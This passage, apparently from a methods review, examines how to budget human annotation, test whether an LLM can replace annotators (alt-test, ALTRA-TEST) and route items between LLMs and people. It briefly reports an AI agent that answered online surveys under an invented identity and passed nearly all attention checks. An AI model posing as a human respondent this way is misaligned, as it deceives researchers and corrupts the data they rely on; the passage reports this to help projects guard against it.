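Training a model to predict disagreement is a third use of labels. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) took 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and trained a small language model on labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100. Labels from ten people per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching how people's answers were divided. Learning which items divide people took labels from 20 to 50 people per item. The size of a small dissenting share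 is harder to estimate from a few labels than the majority answer is.

Kohli also tried an approach that needed no extra annotation, training the model on majority labels with the same small amount of uncertainty added to every item. This improved the match with the average split, but it couldn't teach the model which items divide people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels, while real labels from 100 people raised it to 0.64.

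However, Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the runs with more people per item also used far more labels. Fifty labels for each of the 2,179 training items is almost 109,000 labels. The experiment doesn't show whether researchers with that budget would learn more from fifty labels per item or from ten labels each on five times as many items.

These findings suggest that a project measuring how often an LLM matches the majority usually needs to budget for more items, labelled by many different people. A project measuring how opinion divides needs at least ten labels per item, and two to five times as many if it also has to identify the divisive items.

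### Experts or crowdworkers

Recruitment also determines how much training the annotators have. Jha measured the effect in MultiPref, the dataset he used to compare LLM judges with crowdworkers and experts. Two experts judged each pair of chatbot replies, and they gave different answers on half of the 10,461 pairs, so any "expert majority" on those pairs depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The expert and crowd labels still differed on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups preferred opposite replies on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group had called a tie.

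With two people on each side, this does not show that experts and crowdworkers hold different views. Suppose all four came from one population in which 80% of people prefer the first reply. Two pairs of people, each in agreement, would still choose opposite replies in

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%

of cases, which is more than Jha observed. A second dataset points the same way. There, the two pools were a benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited, who ought to be more alike, and their labels still differed on 30.5% of 246 items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

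The three LLM judges agreed more often with the crowd, which is better evidence of a real difference because a judge should agree equally often with two samples from the same population. However, the difference in agreement is modest. When Jha included items on which a judge had given inconsistent verdicts, the gaps fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero.

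Despite this disagreement, both pools ranked the six chatbots that had written the replies in the same order, as did the two pools in the second dataset. Jha shows that this was partly luck. Switching pools typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two points, and when he resampled the items, the order changed in 28% of cases. With more chatbots in the same range of win rates, the gaps between them are smaller, so a change somewhere in the ranking becomes 86% likely with ten chatbots and almost certain with twenty. A company choosing between two clearly unequal models can probably hire either pool, but a project that trains a model on the individual labels can't count on such errors cancelling out.

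Experts also aren't consistently stricter or more lenient than other raters. In DICES-350, they called many more conversations unsafe than the crowd did. In DIVE, a majority of the raters trained in safety policy passed many images that the larger pool considered harmful, especially biased ones. Part of that gap arises because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two harm ratings. They also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background. Experts are the right choice for applying a written policy, but knowing the policy doesn't make them better at judging whom an image will hurt.

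### Choosing whose judgements count

Once a dataset records who gave each label, its users can decide how much each person's judgement should count, instead of accepting whatever mix of people was recruited. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on the text and the annotator's past ratings and demographic traits. The user then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result. When content moderators designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

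With this method, a platform has to decide explicitly whether the people a comment targets should have more say than their share of the population would give them. Suppose the platform hides any comment to which 30% of the jury would object, and that half of the small group targeted by a comment and 20% of everyone else would object to it. A jury that mirrors the population, with 10% of its members from the group, stays below the threshold, at 23%, while a jury with half its members from the group exceeds it, at 35%. Neither jury is statistically wrong. Majority labels also settle the question, but without anyone having considered it.

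The model predicts the jurors' votes, so the objections about representation that apply to other simulated participants apply here too. The predictions are also likely to be least accurate for groups with few annotators, where the method seems most useful. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits barely helped to predict the ratings of new annotators, so a juror's predicted rating must rest mainly on that person's earlier labels. If a dataset has only three annotators from a group, a jury with six seats for that group will have to use the same three people more than once.

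*Active learning* addresses an earlier stage, when the project is still buying labels. The software repeatedly picks the items from which a model would learn most and asks for their labels. This assumes that any competent annotator would give the same answer. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, have the software choose the annotator as well, buying one label at a time. They compared random choice with three other rules:

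- *Label minority* picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- *Semantic diversity* picks the person whose earlier items were least like the new one.
- *Representation diversity* picks the person whose record of items and labels is least like other people's.

They tested the rules on existing datasets by revealing stored labels one by one. On DICES-990, where about 73 people had judged each conversation, the best model needed 30% to 38% fewer labels than a model trained on all of them. Ordinary active learning, which revealed every available label for each chosen conversation, saved almost no labels. The models also did better for the tenth of annotators whose judgements they predicted worst. Semantic diversity scored 18.4 for these people on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, compared with 12.3 for a model trained on every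 label.

However, most of the benefit came from not buying all 73 labels. Choosing annotators at random saved 37% and scored 16.7 for the worst-predicted tenth, so semantic diversity added only a little. Representation diversity brought the model's predictions closer to the dissenters' labels but further from the overall split of opinion. Because it oversampled dissent without correcting for it, the labels it had bought by the end matched the true level of disagreement on 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random choice.

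On two datasets with only three or four labels per item, the rules made little difference because there were so few annotators to choose from. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that a search for unusual annotators can find careless ones. The method therefore suits teams that have a large pool and good quality checks, and that want to hear dissent early. Other teams lose little by choosing annotators at random and keeping all their labels.

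### Annotators who use LLMs

All the calculations so far assume that the people in the pool give their own answers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by paying Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise LLM text. In a follow-up study, asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to copy and paste cut the estimated rate by about half. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for online research, said they had used LLMs to answer open-ended questions.

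These figures come from writing tasks, where an LLM saves a lot of effort. Fewer people may bother to consult one when picking a label, which takes one click. But software can now do the whole job without a person. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in online surveys while keeping up an invented identity, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The study did not measure how many such agents are in use, but agents have become much more capable since.

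Even moderate contamination with LLM answers hides minority views. Suppose 20% of people would object to a comment, and 30% of annotators submit answers from an LLM that always gives the majority label. The recorded share of objections falls to 14%, and the chance that a panel of three includes an objection falls from 49% to 36%. Annotators who copy the same LLM also share its errors, so they add few effective votes.

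In this example, the LLM agrees with 80% of real people's labels but 86% of the contaminated ones, so a project that compares the LLM with the contaminated labels will overestimate how well it can replace the annotators.

The usual quality checks were designed to catch careless people. Aroyo and colleagues, for instance, removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and an AI agent can easily avoid doing either. Identity checks and supervision of at least some sessions are harder to evade, though they raise the price of each label. A project that needs minority views is better off with fewer labels from verified people than with many that may partly come from the LLM they are meant to supplement.

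## Testing whether an LLM can replace a human annotator

A project can use labels from trusted annotators to check whether an LLM could label the remaining items. The LLM only has to do as well as the person it would replace, and people also disagree with the majority label. The LLM's accuracy against that label, which is the usual check, is therefore not enough on its own to decide this.

In the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, for example, 17% of individual judgements went against the majority of five, which makes the average annotator 83% accurate. This figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the majority. Measured against the other four people, the average annotator's accuracy drops to about 74% (counting a two-to-two split as half right). An LLM with an accuracy of 80% may well be the better choice, since it had no vote in the majority it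 was measured against.

A good score on one task can also be a poor one on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o sort pairs of words into 16 types of relation. It matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but pairs of crowdworkers agreed with each other even less often, at 33%, and GPT-4o did well enough to replace them. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and still did not do well enough to replace any of the three experts. (The experts had labelled few items in common, which made a win harder to establish.)

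### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, or alt-test, compares the LLM with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item that this person labelled, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the person, and the share who gave the same label as the LLM. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.)
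3. Let ρ(LLM) be the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ(person) the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the LLM does.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's share, because the LLM is cheaper. The LLM wins if a one-sided t-test shows that ρ(LLM) > ρ(person) − ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
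6. Accept the LLM if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Ties raise both shares equally, so they don't affect the comparison. The LLM can still win if it is further from the others than the person is on some items, as long as there are few enough of them. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, out of 100 items, the person is closer to the others on 20, the LLM is closer on 18, and they tie on the rest. The gap of two percentage points is well below the allowance, but 100 items are too few to rule out a true gap of ten points. With 400 items in the same proportions, the LLM would win.

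Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. When they varied the allowance, almost every LLM failed on almost every dataset below 0.05, and almost every LLM passed above 0.3. Passing therefore depends partly on how much accuracy researchers will trade for lower costs, so a report that an LLM passed means little unless it states the allowance.

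The experiments covered six LLMs, the newest from 2024, and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt, but results varied within a dataset. For example, on photographs of skin lesions, all the LLMs that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. The LLMs that passed usually needed fewer than 100 items with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

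One pass was misleading. Experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original article, and the majority rating was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed because it also answered 5 most of the time. An LLM that always answered 5 would have passed too, without identifying a single bad summary. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If 89 of 100 summaries have a majority rating of 5 and two have a majority rating of 3, each of the 89 gets a weight of 1.1 and each of the two gets 50.

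### Passing while missing a minority view

The standard test handles minority views badly, which is a separate problem from rare labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label. This judge ties with the left-out annotator when that person voted with the majority, and beats them when they dissented because it matches more of the remaining annotators.

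Suppose five people, A to E, have labelled 500 comments as offensive or not. D and E recognise a regional slur that the other three and the LLM don't know. D and E are also careful, while A, B and C each misread 100 comments.

| Comments | Number | Is A or the LLM closer to the others? | Is D or the LLM closer to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only D and E recognise the slur | 25 | tie | LLM |
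| Only A misreads the comment | 100 | LLM | tie |
| Only B or only C misreads it | 200 | tie | tie |
| Only the LLM misreads it | 100 | A | D |
| Everyone agrees | 75 | tie | tie |

A and the LLM are each closer on 100 comments, so the gap is zero and the LLM wins with an allowance of 0.1. It beats B and C in the same way. D is closer on 100 comments and the LLM on 25, a gap of 0.15, so the LLM loses to D and, for the same reason, to E. Three wins out of five are enough for the LLM to qualify as a replacement, even though it loses to D and E, the only two annotators who recognised the slur.

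The LLM lost to D and E only because it misread so many other comments. It beat them on the comments containing the slur, because they disagreed with A, B and C there. If it misread 25 of the other comments instead of 100, it would beat all five people and still miss every slur. Learning to recognise the slur wouldn't help it in the test. On the 25 comments containing the slur, it would then tie with D and E, whom it used to beat, and still only tie with A, B and C.

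For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest three modifications:

- giving more weight to items that even a single annotator flagged as a problem
- giving a higher quality score to more sensitive annotators or to those from minority groups, both when measuring agreement with the others and when counting wins
- changing how the test scores agreement, for example so that matching a "hate speech" label earns more credit than matching a "harmless" one.

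They don't say how large the weights should be, but the size changes the result in the example. If D and E each have a weight of 2, the first LLM's three wins are 3/7 of the total weight, or 43%, and it fails. The better LLM still passes, because it beats everyone. D's judgement on the slur beats the LLM's only if E, who agrees with D, has more weight than A, B and C combined. If D and E each have a weight of 4, they are closer to the others than the LLM is on the 25 slurs as well as on the 25 comments it misread. The gap is then ten points, which is no longer below the allowance, so the better LLM fails too.

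No quality score can do this for a lone dissenter, because if only D knew the slur, none of the other four would agree with D, whatever their weights. The first modification, used alone, would make matters worse, since an LLM that ignores the slur beats D on the items that would now count for more. Changing how the test scores agreement is more promising. If matching an "offensive" label earned more than three times as much credit as matching a "not offensive" one, an LLM that recognised the slur would beat A, B, C and E on those items. But the LLM would earn the same credit for matching an "offensive" label that someone chose carelessly, so this version needs annotators whose dissent the project has reason to trust.

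### Swapping one label per item

The alt-test also requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must have labelled a fair number of items. Many crowdsourced datasets don't meet these conditions. Omar and colleagues therefore designed ALTRA-TEST, published in November 2026, to work with any dataset that has at least three labels per item, even if nobody recorded who gave them.

The test draws a random sample of the items, with repetition, and three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one of the three on every item with the LLM's label, and computes alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times to see how much the results vary. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a margin:

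margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The LLM may thus increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.6, the margin is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and alpha may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.2, the margin is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and alpha may fall to 0.12. The margin is wider on subjective tasks so that an LLM doesn't fail merely because people disagree. For panels of k people, the margin is multiplied by 3/k, because replacing one label matters less in a larger panel.

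This is more lenient than it looks, because two of the three labels still come from people. A mixed panel contains one pair of people and two pairs made up of a person and the LLM. If the LLM uses each label about as often as people do, then

mixed agreement = (human agreement + 2 × LLM–person agreement) / 3

Setting this equal to the lowest alpha the margin allows gives the level of agreement the LLM itself must reach with a typical person. The figures in the table do not account for sampling error.

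| Human agreement | Margin | Mixed agreement must exceed | LLM–person agreement must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

When human agreement is 0.6, the LLM has to agree with people almost as well as they agree with each other. At 0.2, it can pass with less than half the agreement that people have with each other. At 0.1, an LLM that agreed with people slightly less than expected by chance would be within the margin, so passing would be no evidence of good judgement. By the same formula, random labels fall within the margin once human agreement drops below about 0.13.

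Omar and colleagues found similar results in simulations, where sampling error makes the test somewhat stricter. An LLM that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. These results support their working rule that human agreement should be at least 0.2. Below that, it makes more sense to rewrite the instructions or ask whether the task has any shared signal than to test more LLMs.

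The test works well when there is a shared signal. In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, it accepted 98% of LLMs that were more accurate than the human annotators and about 1% of those that were less accurate. On yes-or-no questions, which are common in moderation, it accepted only 82% of the more accurate LLMs. The test also can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the annotators, because they look like agreement.

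### How often LLMs pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every kind of input, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asked for some reasoning before the answer, the LLM passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). It passed with at least one of up to five types of prompt in 95 pairs (47.3%). The higher figure somewhat overstates the LLMs' performance, because each had several attempts on the same items. The best single method, a majority vote among three of the prompts, passed in 41.3% of pairs.

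Eleven of the 18 models are open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, which lowers the overall rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17. But the task mattered more than the model. All eleven models that could take part passed on rating restaurants from reviews. None passed on rating how lonely the writer of a text was, although the three people who had rated the texts agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90), so high human agreement doesn't mean that an LLM will do the task well.

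No LLM passed the test on hate speech severity either, but some came close. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered alpha only from 0.53 to 0.51, well within the margin of 0.047. It failed because 300 items were too few to rule out a larger drop. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the LLM is worse than a person, because the project may just need more labels.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. LLMs that passed with 300 items needed an average of only 115 to pass. At three labels per item, a test on 100 items takes 300 human labels, which is a small expense for a project with 100,000 comments to label. An LLM that fails can still be useful if the project uses human labels to correct its labels.

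The choice of test also affects the result. The two tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases across the nine datasets that had enough information for the alt-test. For detecting irony, nine LLMs passed ALTRA-TEST and none passed the alt-test. For DICES-350, the chatbot safety conversations, four passed ALTRA-TEST and nine passed the alt-test. Neither task has an answer key, so nobody can say which test was right. Human agreement was only 0.20 in both datasets, and small differences in method are most likely to matter when agreement is that low. Researchers who chose a test after seeing the results could often get the one they wanted.

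### Passing in every group

An LLM can pass ALTRA-TEST, like the alt-test, without representing minority views. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators split into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more errors than the annotators. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed while the larger group dominated, even when it made fewer errors than the annotators. The test worked as intended, since most of the shared signal came from the larger group. But a project that needs both perspectives would have accepted an LLM that ignored the smaller group's views and rejected one that understood them.

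Their first remedy is to run the test separately within each group, using only human labels from that group. They tried this on DICES-350 with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, using each model's best prompt. Four models passed on the pooled data: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only for Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed for Latinx raters and two other groups.

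A company that relied on the pooled result could have chosen any of the four models without noticing the problem. However, the three models only narrowly missed the threshold, and with 13 tests per model, each had many chances to fail at least one. These failures are a good reason to collect more labels from Latinx raters, but they don't show that the models serve those raters badly.

It also doesn't show that the models match Latinx raters worse than white ones. Latinx raters had the highest agreement of the 13 groups (0.25) and white raters the lowest (0.14), which made it much harder for an LLM to pass the test for Latinx raters. By the formula behind the table above, an LLM needs an agreement of about 0.14 with a typical Latinx rater to be within the margin, but only about 0.01 with a typical white rater. Low agreement within a group makes the test easier to pass, and in eight of the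 13 groups agreement was below the recommended 0.2, so passing for those groups is weak evidence that an LLM can replace their raters.

Group-wise testing also needs at least three labels per item from each group, so small groups usually require quotas. The test can't help people who share an unusual view but no recorded trait, such as those who know a regional slur. Omar and colleagues point out that choosing panels with varied labels can't replace group information, because the variation can come from carelessness as easily as from different perspectives.

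### Testing for too much agreement

The second remedy doesn't need group information. Any LLM that raises agreement passes the standard test, and the LLM raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. Such an LLM suits a project that needs one label per item, but it may have raised agreement by removing dissent.

The *equivalence* variant therefore requires the change in alpha to stay within the margin in both directions. An LLM fails if it makes the panel much less or much more consistent. A failing LLM may still be a good annotator, but the test could not show that it is interchangeable with a typical person.

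This stricter test needs much more data. With the usual margin, almost nothing passes, so Omar and colleagues widened it slightly by replacing 0.1 in the formula with 0.125. In simulations, an LLM exactly as accurate as the human annotators still passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A project with a few hundred items should expect to reject many LLMs that are as accurate as its annotators.

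Passing the test also has limited meaning because alpha is an average over all the items. An LLM could side with the majority on every divisive comment, make enough mistakes on the easy ones to bring agreement back down, and still pass. The underlying problem is that the test uses one LLM label per item, which can't show how opinion divides. Omar and colleagues leave a test of the LLM's whole distribution of answers to future work. Until one exists, a project that needs a record of how opinion divides should compare the predicted and actual splits directly, using measures like Ni and colleagues' distribution error and variance correlation, and keep asking people about the items where the splits differ.

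### Items with more than one defensible rating

Both tests treat a person's label as the only answer that person would accept, but people often accept more than one. Someone may think a sarcastic comment could fairly be called toxic or not toxic, and tick "not toxic" because the form allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this format *forced choice* and compare it with asking for a *response set*, in which people select every answer they consider reasonable.

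For a yes-or-no question, and ignoring careless errors, the recorded share of "toxic" labels under forced choice is

recorded share = t + b × s

where t is the share of people who accept only "toxic", b is the share who accept both answers, and s is how often people who accept both choose "toxic".

Suppose that 10% of people accept only "toxic", 60% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept both. If people in the last group choose "toxic" one time in ten, the recorded share of "toxic" labels is 10% + 30% × 0.1 = 13%. Now take an LLM that, over many runs, accepts the same answers in the same proportions, but chooses "toxic" eight times in ten when it accepts both. Its share is 10% + 30% × 0.8 = 34%, so it looks far too strict even though it accepts the same answers as people do. A second LLM that accepts only "toxic" in 13% of runs and only "not toxic" in the rest would match the human share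 exactly, but its labels would not show that 40% of people find "toxic" a reasonable answer.

This can change which comments a platform hides. If its rule is to hide any comment that at least 30% of people could reasonably call toxic, this one would stay up under the forced-choice labels and be hidden under the response sets. It can also change which LLM a project chooses. The conference version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges selected by comparing forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The typical loss is smaller, but a project can't tell from forced-choice labels alone whether it has chosen a worse judge.

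Guerdan and colleagues also show how to estimate response sets from forced-choice labels, if one knows how often people make errors and how they choose when they accept several answers. They assume that everyone who accepts the same answers chooses between them in the same way. This is doubtful for offensive language, because people whom a comment targets may well choose "offensive" when in doubt, while others choose "not offensive".

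Asking people directly is safer. For a yes-or-no question, the project can add a "maybe" option and tell people to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 combinations of answers, so it is easier to let people tick every rating they would accept. This takes more effort per item, but a small batch is enough for choosing between LLMs. ALTRA-TEST could in principle use such answers too, since it works with any suitable measure of how far two labels differ. Its margin would need recalibrating.

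## Deciding item by item whether the LLM or people should judge

An LLM may judge most of the items in a task well even if it fails a replacement test on the whole task, and it will get some wrong even if it passes. Many projects therefore use *routing*, deciding for each item whether the LLM or people will label it.

### When a human label is worth its price

The basic rule is to ask a person when

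p × C > h

where p is the chance that the LLM's label is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong label and h is the price of a human label. If a wrong label costs a platform $2 and a human label costs 10 cents, a person is worth asking whenever p is above 5%.

Suppose the platform has 10,000 comments, and the LLM has a 1% chance of error on each of 8,000 of them and a 20% chance on each of the other 2,000. If people make no errors, the costs are as follows.

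| Who labels the comments | Human labels | Wrong labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM labels all of them | $0 | 480, costing $960 | $960 |
| People label all of them | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| People label the 2,000 risky ones | $200 | 80, costing $160 | $360 |

People make errors too. If a person would be wrong with probability q, the rule becomes (p − q) × C > h. When q is 10%, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%, so the LLM should judge a comment that it has a 12% chance of getting wrong.

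A team with a fixed budget for human annotation doesn't need to know C. It can send people the items with the largest p − q until the money runs out. But it still has to estimate p and decide what "wrong" means in a judgement task. Nearly all the methods below count a label as wrong when it differs from the majority label or from one person's label.

### Learning to defer

The simplest way to apply the rule is to take a finished model and hand over every item on which its confidence falls below a threshold. This ignores q. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model and the handover rule together and takes the person's errors into account. Training minimises

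total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on item i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on item i)]

where sᵢ is 1 if the item goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. The model's errors count only on the items it keeps, so training can specialise it in those. An older method, rejection learning, puts a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every item, for example because the person is never wrong.

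They illustrate the difference with a skin cancer detection model that is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should classify them despite its low confidence.

Their experiments used two prediction tasks with known outcomes: whether defendants would reoffend and how ill patients were. Other trained models, with access to extra information, stood in for people. In one experiment, the researchers made the simulated person unreliable for some cases by flipping answers about younger defendants, or about male patients, with 30% probability. Learning to defer sent the simulated person fewer of these cases and more of the others. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone, even though the person was less accurate overall than the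 model. When the person was consistently accurate, setting thresholds after training worked about as well as learning to defer, so joint training mainly helps when people's reliability varies from item to item.

Whether the LLM or a person should judge an item depends on whose view the project wants. Suppose the project wants to know how women on average would judge a comment, but the only available annotators are men. Amin and colleagues found that people are particularly bad at estimating the judgements of a group they don't belong to, so the LLM's estimate may be the better choice even when it is uncertain.

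Few projects can retrain a commercial LLM, but a project can train a small separate model to decide whether the LLM or a person should judge each item, if it has labelled examples that show where the LLM and the people go wrong.

### Four sources of confidence

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the labels are right, so that, for example, 90% of the labels with a score of 90% are right. The cost rule requires calibrated scores because it compares a probability with a price. With a fixed human budget, the scores only have to put the riskiest items first.

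**Stated confidence** is a number the LLM gives when asked how sure it is. Any LLM can be asked for one. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the share of annotators who chose each label, using two open models with 8 billion parameters to detect sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. Without extra training, the models' implied shares were off by 0.39 to 0.42 on average for sarcasm. Answering "50%" every time would have been off by only about 0.26, judging by the dataset's average level of agreement. The models were barely better than that constant answer for sentiment and somewhat better for offensiveness. Adding two worked examples to the prompt generally improved the labels but increased the average error in the stated shares.

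**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer. Many commercial models don't provide them. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with stated confidence on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, logic and programming. Token probabilities were better calibrated and gave more stable results. When a small model shared the work with people under a 5% error limit, token probabilities saved more money on four of the five benchmarks. On logic puzzles they saved 44%, compared with 1% for stated confidence.

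**Agreement across prompts or models** can be used to find difficult items, on the assumption that LLM answers vary more on them. This takes several calls per item, which still cost little compared with a person. When Nakamura and colleagues varied the prompt slightly, most models changed their answers significantly more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed about. But agreement is weak evidence that a label is right, since LLMs make many of the same errors. Zeng and colleagues found that CoAnnotating, an earlier method that divides work according to the LLM's uncertainty, exceeded the error limit they had set, even after they calibrated it.

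**A second model can act as a critic**, reading the item and the first model's label and estimating the chance that the label is wrong. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried six models as critics of GPT-4o's labels on images, short texts and medical questions. They scored each critic by the share of GPT-4o's errors that people could correct with a given human budget, averaged over all budgets. The best critic was usually a different model, though GPT-4o was nearly as good at criticising its own labels. Asking the critic to reason step by step improved the score by up to 22%, but such reasoning didn't consistently improve labelling. Critics that used token probabilities beat the best critics that stated their estimates in words or numbers on only two of the six datasets, mainly because the strongest critics were commercial models that didn't reveal those probabilities.

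Token probabilities have an advantage within one open model, but a stronger closed model that only states an estimate may still do better. All the models in these three comparisons are also well behind today's best, so a project should test the signals on its own items. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to show whether the LLM's errors fall mostly among its low scores.

### HyPAC and its guarantee on error

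A score still needs a threshold, and a badly chosen one can let through many more errors than a project expects. HyPAC chooses two thresholds so that total error stays below a limit. A lower threshold, u₁, and an upper one, u₂, divide the items into three regions by their uncertainty score:

- If the score is at most u₁, a fast, cheap LLM gives the label.
- If it is above u₁ but no higher than u₂, a slower reasoning model does.
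- If it is above u₂, a person does.

To find the thresholds, the project first runs both models on a random calibration sample and buys human labels for most of it. For every possible pair of thresholds, it then works out what the error rate on the sample would have been, adds a margin for chance, and rejects the pair if the total exceeds the limit. If every calibration item has a human label, the total is

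upper bound = e + 1.645 × √(e(1 − e) / m)

where e is the observed error rate and m is the number of calibration items. Suppose the limit is 5% and a pair of thresholds gives 3% error. With 400 items the bound is 4.4%, so the pair is acceptable. With 100 items the bound is 5.8% and the project has to choose lower thresholds, which send more items to people. Of the acceptable pairs, HyPAC takes the cheapest.

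The guarantee is that, in at least 95% of calibration samples, the chosen thresholds keep the true error rate within the limit. It holds however good or bad the models are, but only if the calibration items are a random sample of the kind of items to be labelled. (The margin in the formula is an approximation that works best with large samples. Stricter versions exist.)

The reported cost reduction of 78.51% is for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using two small Qwen3 models and a 5% limit on the error rate. The actual error rate averaged 4.0%. On the other four benchmarks, savings ranged from 46% on logic puzzles to 86% on programming. The three-way split helped less than these figures suggest, because dividing the mathematics problems between only people and the fast model already saved 71%.

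Zeng and colleagues measured cost in tokens and counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer a model could give. A saving of 78.51% therefore means that people labelled at most 21.5% of the items. This saving excludes the human labels used for calibration, which make little difference for a million items but a lot for a thousand.

More importantly for judgement tasks, all five benchmarks have answer keys, and the method treats the human label as the truth. It also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one. That is plausible in mathematics, but Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models usually predicted the split of opinion on divisive items less accurately than ordinary chat models. For divisive items in HyPAC's middle region, using the reasoning model could therefore cost more and give worse judgements.

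### Routers with a fixed human budget

In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that reasoning always helps. They built the router for Wayfair, an online furniture shop that has to decide whether a photograph can be a product's main image. The photograph must satisfy eleven rules, some objective, such as having no text on the image, and others subjective, such as the product being the main focus.

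For each photograph, a small network trained on 6,550 labelled examples predicts the chances that the model is right without reasoning, right with reasoning, and wrong both ways. A person decides if the last chance is high or the first two are both low. Otherwise, the router uses reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth the extra tokens. This is the cost rule again, with a reasoning model in place of a person.

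The new router was 82.8% accurate with people reviewing 21.7% of the photographs. A simpler router that used the models' stated confidence was 82.0% accurate with people reviewing 20.0%. Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed photograph as correct, so part of this small difference comes from the extra review. On the photographs the models kept, accuracy was about 78.0% for the new router and 77.5% for the simpler one. The gain in reasoning tokens was clearer. The new router used 66% fewer than always reasoning, while the simpler one used 55% fewer.

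The model was wrong both with and without reasoning on 14% to 17% of photographs for the four most contested rules, all of them subjective. This never happened on the six objective rules. More reasoning would therefore have been a poor substitute for asking people about the subjective rules. But "wrong" here means different from the reviewers' label, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers sometimes disagree with each other about borderline photographs.

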